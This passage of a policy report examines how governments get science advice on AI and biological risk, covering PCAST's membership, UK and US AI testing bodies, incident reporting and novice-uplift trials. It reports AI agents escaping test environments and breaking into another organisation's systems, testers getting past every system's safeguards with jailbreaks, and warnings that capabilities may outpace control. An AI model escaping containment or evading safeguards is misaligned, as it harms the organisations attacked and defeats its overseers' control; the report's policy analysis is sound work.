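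The US Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement that committees be "fairly balanced" is hard to enforce. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken the Act, partly because all its members came from law enforcement. Other courts have found the phrase too vague for judges to apply. An agency that leaves out an entire discipline therefore runs a small legal risk.

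The committee's meetings must normally be open. The department announces each one in advance in the Federal Register, a federal official approves the agenda and attends, and the public can submit written comments. The committee keeps minutes and makes its papers available. For example, a Federal Register (2021) notice invited the public to an online PCAST meeting. PCAST's published minutes, *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), list all 28 members at that time.

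Finally, the committee expires after two years unless the government renews it or Congress has set a different term. The White House order *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (September 2025) extended PCAST and 21 other committees until 30 September 2027. The two-year limit is meant to close committees that are no longer needed, but it also lets any president end work on a slow risk by not renewing the committee responsible for it.

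Presidents can also act sooner. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* counted about 160 committees that the administration eliminated in 2025, almost a third of them against the recommendation of the agencies in charge. In Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, White House spokesperson Kush Desai defended the cuts, calling the committees redundant and saying they had done little to inform policy during Covid-19. Some probably were redundant, but that would not explain why the administration overruled so many agencies that wanted to keep theirs.

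Committees that Congress created are harder to close, as AIP points out, but their members can still be dismissed. In January 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency kept two of its most influential science panels but dismissed all their members, which an email to them called a "reset", according to Connecticut Public (2025). AAU's *National Science Board Dismissals Call Attention to Broader Issue* reports that the administration later dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation. A law meant to make an advisory body independent therefore needs to cover the dismissal of its members as well as the abolition of the body.

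### Discussing classified biology and company secrets

The university laboratory from the earlier example has found that a new AI model gives students real help in redesigning a virus. A committee under the Act now has to discuss the finding. It can do so in private if the responsible official (for PCAST, the Secretary of Energy) decides in writing, with reasons, that the discussion falls under one of the exemptions Congress has listed. One exemption covers properly classified information about defence or foreign policy. Another covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, such as a developer's unpublished test results.

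The committee should close only the part of the meeting that needs it. PCAST has done this, announcing a "partially closed" meeting in the Federal Register. The government still has to announce the meeting, keep minutes and publish a yearly summary of what the committee did in closed sessions. It cannot keep the committee's existence, charter or membership secret, or close every meeting just because the subject is sensitive.

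The Act has no exemption for information just because it is dangerous, which is a problem for biology. If the laboratory's method is unclassified, an official may have to classify it before the committee can safely discuss it, and members without a clearance must then leave the room. The PCAST order allows the chairs to request clearances for members, but they need to ask early because background checks can take months.

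Subcommittees offer a partial solution. A small group of virologists and AI testers with security clearances can usually meet in private and report to the full committee, which then debates the group's findings in public as far as secrecy allows. The PCAST order permits such groups. But if the full committee approves a subcommittee's conclusions without properly deliberating, the subcommittee's meetings must also follow the open-meeting rules.

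Closing a committee's meetings to the public does not keep a company's secrets from competitors who sit on the committee. An AI developer may be willing to show a weakness in its model to officials, but not to the head of a competing firm. A committee with several technology executives could therefore have the legal power to hear confidential evidence but find nobody willing to provide it. The Act gives committees no power to demand documents from companies.

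### Who sits on PCAST

Trump named the council's first 13 outside members on 25 March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). That was 14 months after the order that re-established the council. President Biden was also slow, taking eight months from his inauguration, according to Ars Technica's *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists* (2026). While the seats were empty, Representative Valerie Foushee complained in a letter that the council had made no public effort to preserve American leadership in science. The council's executive director, the AI policy expert Lynne Parker, left in August 2025, and the White House had announced no successor by April 2026, according to *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations.

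*White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and their jobs. Twelve run, have run or invest in technology companies. Seven come from computing, chips and the internet: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, Safra Catz and Larry Ellison of Oracle, Michael Dell of Dell, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD. Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist. Jacob DeWitte runs a nuclear company and Bob Mumgaard a fusion company. David Friedberg led a farming technology firm, and Fred Ehrsam co-founded a cryptocurrency exchange and now runs a neurotechnology start-up. The thirteenth, John Martinis, is a university physicist.

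None of the 13 members made a career in biological research, medicine, public health or biosecurity. Friedberg's crop business and Ehrsam's brain-device business come closest, but neither is closely related to pandemics. FABBS counted four members with doctorates, and Scientific American counted at least nine billionaires.

Trump could still change the balance by appointing more members. The order seems to leave room for nine, since it counts the two White House chairs among the 24 members it allows. Nature's report on the appointments (2026) quotes an estimate of 11.

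Earlier councils had a different mix of members. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served were university scientists and only two were chief executives, according to Taylor. Companies usually sent a research head or chief technology officer. Nvidia's member under Biden was its chief scientist, William Dally, but is now its chief executive. The Biden council's 28 members in April 2024 included the oncologist Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the physician Lisa Cooper and Frances Arnold, who won a Nobel Prize for directing the evolution of enzymes.

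### Advisers with a stake in the answer

Critics' first complaint about the new council is that it lacks expertise. "Not a single biologist and only one university researcher on PCAST," wrote Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, in a post quoted in Nature. He thinks this leaves the country badly prepared for an age of biotechnology. The order itself lists advanced biotechnology, along with AI and quantum computing, among the technologies that could change the global balance of power.

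The other complaint is that members would be advising on their own business. Export rules decide where Nvidia and AMD can sell their most advanced chips. Compulsory tests before release would delay Meta's and Google's products and cost the companies money. Oracle rents out data centres, Dell sells the servers that fill them, and nuclear companies hope to sell them power. These interests matter even if members act in good faith, because someone who has spent years building a product quickly may sincerely believe that delay is the greater danger.

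The council's defenders can point to its members' expertise. The National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) notes that Brin, Huang and Su are elected members of the National Academy of Engineering and that Martinis has a Nobel Prize. Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, called Martinis and Su "outstanding". Executives also know things that professors don't, such as how many chips the industry will produce next year. And a president is more likely to listen to people he chose and respects. Zakri Abdul Hamid, a former science adviser to Malaysia's prime minister, told Nature that a leader's willingness to listen matters more than anything else in the system.

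David Sacks, one of PCAST's chairs, said that its recommendations would help to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI and other advanced technologies. The council's membership makes sense for that purpose, but it makes much less sense for judging severe risks, and PCAST now has a report on AI risk to write. Knowing how to build a chip does not qualify anyone to judge whether an AI model could help a novice grow a virus. Executives do not need 12 of the 13 outside seats, because the council could learn most of what they know by calling them as witnesses. The order already directs it to seek information from the private sector.

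Replacing the executives with scientists would not remove every conflict of interest. A virologist whose laboratory alters dangerous viruses has a stake in how strictly the government regulates such work. Wilsdon and colleagues warn more generally that a science adviser who also helps set research budgets may be seen as a lobbyist for science. A committee with no interests in the subject would probably know very little about it, so governments should choose members whose interests conflict with one another. PCAST does badly by this standard because nearly all its members from AI and computing would gain from faster growth and lighter rules.

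US law offers some protection against conflicts of interest by treating many outside advisers as "special government employees". They must disclose their finances and stay out of matters in which they have a financial interest, unless an official waives this ban because the government needs their expertise. The ban covers matters that concern particular companies or an identifiable group, such as a single industry. It often does not cover advice on broad national policy, although such advice can be worth more to a company than any single contract. Other advisers sit as "representatives", who speak openly for an industry or group and do not have to be impartial.

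The European Commission uses a different safeguard, which Nature describes. Since 2016, specialists in its Scientific Advice Mechanism have collected and summarised the evidence, while seven chief scientific advisers have written the recommendations and presented them to politicians in person. As a result, people who work in a field do not shape the policy for it. A council on AI risk could copy this by having engineers from AI companies help explain what the models can do and people from outside the industry decide what to recommend. The seven advisers still depend on the specialists' summary, though, and may not notice what it leaves out.

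### What people in science advice think of it

In 2024, Nature surveyed people familiar with these systems about how well the systems work. It sent the survey to about 6,000 people around the world, most of them on the mailing list of the International Network for Governmental Science Advice, a professional network based in New Zealand. It received 393 full or partial replies, a response rate of 6–7%. Roughly half of the respondents worked in research and half in government or an advisory group, with some overlap.

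Eighty per cent of respondents rated their own country's science advice system as patchy or worse, 78% said that science advisers lack influence, and 70% said that governments do not use such advice routinely. Eighty per cent thought that policymakers understand too little science, and 73% thought that researchers understand too little about policy. More than 60% said that the advice lacks a diversity of people or viewpoints. Three quarters wanted advisers to cover the possible benefits and harms of AI.

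The survey also asked whether respondents agreed with the former UK prime minister Margaret Thatcher that "advisers advise and ministers decide". About half agreed and 35% disagreed. Because specialists disagree on how far an adviser should go towards recommending a policy, each body needs its own written rule on this.

These figures are weak evidence about governments in general. The 80% who were dissatisfied amount to about 310 people, and the 5,600 who did not answer the survey may have ignored it because they had no complaint. People on the mailing list of a science advice network are also likely to think that governments should listen to science advisers more. Respondents from poorer countries were much more likely to call their system poor, so the overall figure depends partly on which countries the respondents came from.

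The survey also cannot show which form of advice works best. Only 250 people named their country, and 26 of those were in North America. Even a random sample of 26 would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The questions covered routine advice and emergencies such as Covid-19, not risks decades away. SGI's assessment, which predates the US cuts of 2025, is much more positive. It gives Germany, the UK and the US 9 out of 10 each for their ability to use scientific knowledge. But SGI's score relies on expert judgement too, and neither source measures whether decisions improved.

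Better evidence may be hard to get. Peter Gluckman, the former New Zealand adviser, told Nature that good advice often leads a government to drop a bad idea quietly, which leaves nothing to measure. Most countries also do not regularly evaluate their advisory systems. The designers of a new body therefore have to rely mostly on known failures, and they can guard against several of these in its terms of reference.

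### Questions for the terms of reference

The founding document should answer these questions before the government names any members:

- Who can put a subject on the agenda? A body that only answers questions will miss whatever officials have not noticed. One simple rule would let members choose at least one subject a year themselves.
- How far ahead must it look? If the document does not mention a period, urgent business will probably fill every meeting. Ten years or more would cover the risks that the UK's two-year and five-year scores leave out.
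- Does it recommend a policy or only set out options? The US National Academy of Sciences is moving towards reports that give the advantages and disadvantages of each option, partly because its panels have sometimes found it difficult to agree.
- Which kinds of knowledge must have a seat? "Diverse expertise" is too vague, as PCAST shows. A body that covers both AI and biotechnology could require at least one virologist, one biosecurity specialist and one person who tests AI models and does not work for a developer.
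- Who appoints the members, for how long, and who can dismiss them? Terms that end in different years make it harder for a new government to replace everyone at once, but only if it also needs a stated reason to dismiss someone early.
- Which interests must members declare, and when must they leave the room? The rule should cover shares, consulting fees and research grants. It should also apply to broad policy questions, which US law often leaves out.
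- Who will see secret material? Some members should apply for clearances before the first meeting. The document should also name the official who decides what to do with a finding that is dangerous but unclassified.
- What must the body publish, and by when? A deadline for a public summary of any secret report would prevent long delays. The sponsoring department should be able to remove secrets from the text but not conclusions it dislikes.
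- Who pays for the staff? Unpaid members with other jobs rely on their staff to read the evidence and write the drafts. A department that controls the staff can slow the work down without ever refusing a request.
- How quickly must it answer an urgent question? A small group with permission to give a provisional answer within a week could help while the full body takes several months.
- When does it end, and what happens if nobody renews it? An expiry date forces a useful review. For a slow risk, it may be safer for the body to continue unless the government publishes its reasons for closing it.

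## Getting technical evidence from AI developers and laboratories

A council with the right members still has to find out what AI models can do. The companies that build the models usually know this months before anyone else, and they decide how much to disclose. Officials gather the rest from several sources, each with weaknesses.

| Channel | Who controls the information | What could bias it |
| --- | --- | --- |
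| Government AI security institute | The institute, for models it can obtain | Too little time or computing power; staff who came from the companies and may go back |
| Access before release | The developer, and sometimes its home government | Either can withhold a model or limit the tests |
| Company reports and briefings | The developer | It picks the tests, the wording and the moment, and has a product to sell |
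| Intelligence assessments | The intelligence agencies | Outsiders cannot check secret sources, and agencies know most about people they already watch |
| Incident reports | The developer, then the authority that receives the report | Companies may miss an incident or define it narrowly |
| Commissioned laboratory trials | The researchers and whoever pays them | Small samples, and models that are out of date by publication |
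| International AI Safety Report | Its chair and writers | It uses published work only |

Testers with full access can still reach the wrong answer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails a task with a little computing power may succeed with more, so a minister's briefing should state how much computing power the test used alongside its result.

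Intelligence agencies can add evidence about whether anybody is trying to cause harm, which testers cannot know. Ken McCallum, head of the UK's domestic security service, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). But outsiders cannot tell whether such a warning is based on evidence of real plots or on the same test results that everyone else has read. An adviser with a security clearance should ask which it is, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

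### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said at the time that it would focus on serious security risks, such as weapons and cyber attacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its research is still broader than the new name suggests, and includes work on how people could keep control of AI systems that do not behave as intended.

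The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The government announced another £120 million for it in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The institute spends much of that money competing with companies for staff. It advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* at a salary of up to £145,000, nearly half of it a technical allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. Several of its leaders used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They know how the companies test their models, but their past employment raises the same concern about divided loyalties as having executives on an advisory council.

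The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release, but that access can disappear quickly, as events in 2026 showed. In April the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model. In September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its next model, Mythos 5.1. The institute depends on American companies for the models it most needs to test, even though the UK has the better-funded testers.

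When the institute does get a model, its findings can reach ministers quickly. About a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, ministers cited the institute's results in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. They reported that Mythos was much better at cyber attacks than any model the institute had tested before, and that the institute estimated such capabilities were doubling every four months, rather than every eight as it had previously estimated.

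In mid-2026 Jade Leung was both the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, which gave the institute a direct link to the prime minister. On 29 November the institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (AI Security Institute, 2026). His office published the letter the next day, and he quoted it to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham used the letter to argue for an agreement among the G-20 countries in 2027.

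The wording Burnham quoted gives a minister both a conclusion and a measure of how far to trust it, which many official warnings do not. With such a short route, though, the prime minister may find it hard to separate the finding from the recommendation if the same person helps to run the tests and advises on policy.

Parliament has found it harder than the prime minister to hear from the institute. In September 2026 a committee of the UK Parliament complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for a reply, in which the institute proposed a date when members would be away. Parliament may have to write the law on AI testing, so it needs to hear from the testers too, and the institute's founding document could have required this.

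### The US centre and the White House

The US Department of Commerce created an AI Safety Institute in late 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to work on voluntary standards, test for demonstrable dangers such as biological weapons and cyber attacks, and assess foreign models. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the government began to call AI "Super Intelligence".

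The US centre for AI safety receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also the centre's acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

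Like its British counterpart, the centre depends on cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 created an opt-in system for reviewing models before release. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) reports that officials had finished the detailed framework by August but not published it, and that the order indicated some of the benchmarks would stay confidential. The president's advisers arranged to discuss voluntary testing with staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 4 August, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026).

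The government does have one strong source of influence over developers: its spending. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) describes companies pitching safety measures to keep their federal contracts, while lawmakers criticised the whole approach as "ad-hoc". A developer with large contracts has a good reason to open its models to testers, but developers that sell nothing to the government and anyone who releases a model for free download do not.

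The centre used to report its results through the Commerce Department. In about April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials, OSTP director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. Cairncross's office also asked the companies to hold models back from the UK, so his job now covers both model testing and decisions about which allies may see the models.

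Supporters of the move argue that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to the Associated Press article on ABC News. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. The UK institute is close to the prime minister, so being close to the president is not a problem in itself. The end of publication matters more, because nobody outside can now compare the testers' findings with what the White House announces. Kratsios also co-chairs PCAST, which is writing the president's report on AI risk. The council may therefore get the centre's evidence easily, but Kratsios would have to approve any criticism of testing that he helps to manage.

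### Incident reports go to the states first

Some AI developers in the United States must now report accidents under state law. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's will go to a new office in its financial regulator. California also requires large developers to send regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

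California may forward reports to the federal government but does not have to. Otherwise, the federal government relies on voluntary company briefings and tests, a federal protocol for reporting breaches, and public information. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reports that his administration has not explained how it will check compliance.

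An emergency office in Sacramento may therefore hold the country's best record of AI accidents, which the federal staff who test models for the president may never have seen. A standing agreement to share reports would require few resources, and the federal testers could offer technical help in return.

Even complete sharing would miss some early warnings, because these laws mainly cover incidents that have caused harm or shown a serious loss of control. The university laboratory that found an AI model helping students to redesign a virus would have nothing to report under them, because nobody has been hurt and the university did not develop the model. A government that wants warnings of this kind needs a separate body to receive them, with staff who can keep dangerous details secret.

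After an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, a letter published by the UK Parliament in September 2026 asked ministers what reporting requirements existed and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. That summer, companies had disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. These disclosures are welcome, but under a voluntary system governments cannot tell how many incidents went undisclosed.

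### The International AI Safety Report

Most countries have no testers of their own and depend on what others publish. The International AI Safety Report is the main attempt to give them a common summary of the science. The UK launched it with 28 countries and the European Union at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. According to the second full edition, published in February 2026, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

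*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) examines how the first, interim version of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI was written. Experts from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations commented on drafts and could record dissent, but the chair had full editorial control. The Irish representative objected that the tone was "excessively negative". The writers used only published sources and had no way to include classified or company data.

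That last limit matters most to an adviser, because the newest evidence about AI is often a company secret. The obvious alternative, a process like that of the UN's climate panel, would be even slower. Pouget and colleagues point out that the panel, whose summaries 195 governments approve line by line, takes five to seven years to complete each cycle. Governments trust those summaries partly because they helped to write them, but an AI report produced that way would describe models no longer in use.

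Bengio also sits on the UK AI Security Institute's advisory board, and the institute hosts the report's secretariat, so a minister should not treat agreement between the report and the institute as independent confirmation. The institute publishes some evidence of its own that small countries can use. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of tests, including searches for "universal jailbreaks", which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, but they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

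### Does AI help a novice make a pathogen?

The most direct evidence on whether AI can help a beginner make a dangerous virus comes from a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resemble making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers, so those filters cannot explain any failure of the models to help.

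Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). That difference is not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Even if ten people with AI had finished, twice as many as without it, the difference would not have met the usual standard for significance.

Hong and colleagues did find signs of a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps in the work, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful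 than any other resource, including the AI models.

AI helped novices much more with biology problems on a computer than with laboratory work in Hong's trial. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, and that they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. Laboratory work also takes practised hands and the ability to notice what has gone wrong, which may explain the difference. An adviser who cited only one of these studies would mislead the minister, whether it alarmed or reassured her.

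The UK AI Security Institute made a stronger claim in December 2025, writing that AI systems were already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them (quoted in the online encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*). Hong's trial gives this claim some support for single tasks but none for the whole sequence. In one of the early tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, though even this difference could be due to chance.

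Developers' judgements about their newer models look more worrying. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for help with new kinds. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold in the model's safety report, *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). In November the company judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

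These judgements are compatible with the trial's results. The models they concern are more than a year newer than those Hong's participants used, and a model can give serious help with part of the work without enabling a beginner to complete all of it. The standard of proof also differs, because Hong and colleagues asked whether their data showed a benefit, while a cautious developer asks whether it can rule one out. When Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold, but it had not established that it did. Hong's trial began the following month, with models of the same generation, and its results would not have settled the question for Anthropic.

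A developer's judgement still deserves some suspicion, because a developer can advertise a model's capability by calling it dangerous or avoid expensive restrictions by calling it safe. EconoTimes reports that the UK institute found models getting better at biology questions but still struggling to finish a complete design task, which suggests that today's models are somewhere between safe and dangerous.

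The adviser could give the minister these two sentences:

In a laboratory trial, AI models from mid-2025 did not clearly help beginners complete tasks similar to those needed to make a virus, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of their success rate. Today's models are more capable, and at least one developer treats its models as possibly able to give serious help with known biological weapons. We therefore have low confidence that beginners still gain little from AI.

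These sentences are an assessment, so they contain no recommendation. If the minister wants more confidence, the government could pay researchers to repeat the trial with current models. The new trial would need more participants, or tasks that more beginners can finish, to detect a doubling.

### When companies brief the government on their own risks

In 2026 much of the White House's information about AI and biology seems to have come from one developer, OpenAI. The company held several briefings on biological risk with the White House and about half a dozen agencies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which relays an August Washington Post report. A year earlier OpenAI had hosted more than 50 government experts at a summit on using its models for biodefence. It has since worked with the administration on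 supplying Rosalind, a special version of GPT for biodefence.

Officials have good reason to accept briefings from AI developers. OpenAI can describe tests that nobody else has run, and companies sometimes volunteer bad news. For example, Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April 2026 sped up the US administration's work on AI security.

But a company that explains how dangerous its models are is also advising on rules it will have to follow. It can choose which tests to present and stress risks it sells remedies for. It may honestly believe that the best defence against AI-designed pathogens is more AI, and it would profit if the government agreed. The US rules on advisory committees probably do not cover such briefings, so they offer little protection.

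The danger is greatest when nobody in government can challenge the evidence. At the end of the Biden administration, about 30 people in the White House worked on biological security. The Trump administration cut that team, and at times nobody there worked only on the subject. The administration reopened the White House pandemic office in spring 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began. A White House official told the Post that the administration's commitment to dealing with these risks was "clear and ongoing", but experts told the newspaper that this was still not enough.

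Officials can make company briefings more useful by asking for the results of every test the company ran, including those that showed nothing, and by having government biologists in the room. CAISI could then repeat a few of the tests. A written record of each meeting, even if classified, would let a later inquiry see what the company disclosed and when.

The UK may develop a similar dependence through its AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026. The lab is an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up work on vaccines. The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, largely in computing power, access to their models and technical support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

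Company support is less troubling here than it would be for safety testing, because the lab's job is to defend against disease, not to judge its donors' models. But its staff will become some of the few people in Britain who know both AI and biology well, and ministers will naturally turn to them for advice on regulating AI in biology. The government has not yet announced the members of the lab's planned scientific advisory committee. It would help if some of them did not depend on either company for access to models, and if the lab declared its company support whenever it advised ministers.

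## Coordinating departments from the centre of government

When ministers have evidence they trust, several departments usually have to act on it. For example, stricter checks on made-to-order DNA would need health officials to say which sequences are dangerous, trade officials to deal with the firms, customs officers to watch imports and police to follow up suspicious orders. Each department has its own head, budget and legal powers, and none can give orders to the others.

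### How coordination works

The head of government first names a lead office, which calls the meetings, sets the agenda and keeps the record. The office is usually small and has little money of its own. Its influence comes from direct access to the president or prime minister, because it can report a department's refusal to cooperate the same day.

The lead office then brings the departments together in a committee. US security policy has used much the same three levels of committee since 1989. Officials who know the subject meet first, deputy heads of departments take up whatever those officials cannot settle, and cabinet members deal with what remains before the president decides. This saves senior officials' time, but a determined department can delay a proposal by refusing to agree at each level.

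The committee's main product is a paper with options. A useful paper gives each option's cost and legal basis, the department that would do the work, and which departments object and why. Committees often avoid open disagreement by choosing words that everyone can accept, such as a promise to "explore" stricter checks, and the president then approves a paper that does not commit any department to act.

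A decision also needs one official responsible for it and a deadline. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the budget director 30 days to find out whether any federal grants could pay for AI tools that detect software flaws. The National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies protect power, water and other essential services, have to help, but the White House can hold the budget director responsible for the answer once the 30 days are over.

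Governments often neglect the last step, which is to check that the work gets done. Exercise Cygnus, the UK government's 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, exposed serious gaps. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later found that officials had paused some of the follow-up work because the government needed staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Governments will keep moving staff from long-term risks to urgent ones unless somebody with access to the prime minister keeps asking about the long-term work.

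### One person, a permanent office or a task force

| | One responsible person | Permanent office | Task force with a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US example | Ebola coordinator, 2014–15 | Office of the National Cyber Director | Super Intelligence Force |
| Time to set up | Days | Months, or years if it needs a law | Days or weeks |
| Main advantage | Everyone knows who is in charge | It keeps its staff, records and contacts | Senior people give it their attention |
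| Main danger | The work stops when the person leaves | Departments learn to ignore it | Nobody is left to check delivery |

A single coordinator works best in an emergency. In October 2014 President Obama appointed Ron Klain, a lawyer who had been chief of staff to two vice presidents, to coordinate the response to Ebola. Critics objected that Klain had no medical training, but the government already had plenty of doctors and needed someone who could make its agencies work together. He left after about four months, when the emergency had eased.

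The White House then tried to make the arrangement last, and in 2016 the National Security Council staff included a directorate for global health security. The first Trump administration merged the directorate with others in 2018. Defenders of the merger said that it removed duplication and that people still worked on the subject. Whether or not the merger was justified, an office that depends solely on a president's support can disappear in a reorganisation.

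An office created by law is harder to abolish. The US Congress set up the Office of the National Cyber Director in January 2021 and made its head subject to Senate confirmation. The director reviews departments' cyber security budgets and tells them whether their plans fit national policy, which gives the office some influence over departments that would prefer to ignore it. A president cannot abolish the post alone, but can still leave the director out of important decisions.

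Cabinet members who would not attend a monthly committee for ten years may give a task force serious attention for four months, and its deadline makes disputes harder to put off. For a risk that may take fifteen years to arrive, a government could use a task force to decide departments' responsibilities and a permanent office to make sure departments carry them out. The task force should choose that office early, because its own members will return to their usual jobs when it ends.

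### How the Super Intelligence Force began

In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents developed by OpenAI had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. Dempsey writes in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that many reports of similar behaviour by other developers' products followed, and that one account put the number of incidents in the tens of thousands. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

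The administration first responded with its unpublished framework for voluntary testing. The secrecy made smaller AI developers unhappy, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same day, the White House presented an accord with AI companies, including six leading developers, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, by the software company Emergent, describes the accord as a nonbinding text that endorses independent audits and precautions against cyber, biological and chemical threats. Trump has called it "morally binding". Vice President Vance used the occasion to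 praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October. He wrote that it would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI firms, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds consumers and religious organisations to the list. Besides its four leaders, the force includes the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. It must report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government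 should be responsible for, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

In *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, Stan (2026) points out that the force has no authority in law. It can use powers its members already hold in their own agencies and ask the president to give orders to others.

### The charter and the four leaders

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started the 120-day window, so the window closes on about 12 February 2027.

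| Leader | Home agency | Task or contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
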